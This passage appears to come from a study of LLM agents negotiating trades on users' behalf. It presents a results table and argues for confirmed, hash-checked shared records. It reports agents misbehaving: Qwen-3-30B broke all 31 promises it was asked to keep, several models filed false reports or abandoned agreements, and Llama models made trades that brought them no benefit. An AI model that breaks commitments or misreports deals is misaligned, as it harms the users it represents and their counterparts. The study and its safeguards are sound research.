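| Llama Scout | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 68% |

A confirmed contract helped three of the models a great deal, but the three that already cooperated well gained little or nothing from it. Reaching the goal doesn't make a model a better representative, though, and Ben wouldn't want an agent that avoided disputes by giving the battery away. In the version with direct swaps, the two Llama models made far more trades that brought them no benefit.

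A good model's results also depend on its counterpart, and Ana can choose a careful agent for herself but not for Ben. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other, Qwen broke all 31 of the promises it was asked to keep, and GPT-4.1 scored an average of 0 points. With a confirmed and enforced list, GPT-4.1 scored 54.

The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues showed that newer models still don't routinely report honestly. More information doesn't necessarily help, since agents that could see all of each other's projects abandoned agreements almost as often as agents that couldn't. Future models may improve, but these results are good reasons not to wait for them.

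Separate records diverge when each side writes its own version from memory or from a vague conversation, but they can match if both sides keep the same text. Under AP2, the buyer's agent and the merchant can each keep a copy of the same signed documents, and anyone can check that the copies are identical by comparing their hashes. Ana and Ben therefore don't need a company to hold one central record, as long as both keep the text they confirmed.

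A better model could probably prevent the false reports in the original bike sale on its own, because the four messages contained everything it needed. The sale with two spare batteries is harder. If nobody has mentioned the second battery, even a perfect reader can't find it in the transcript, so Ana's agent would have to think to ask which one Ben means.
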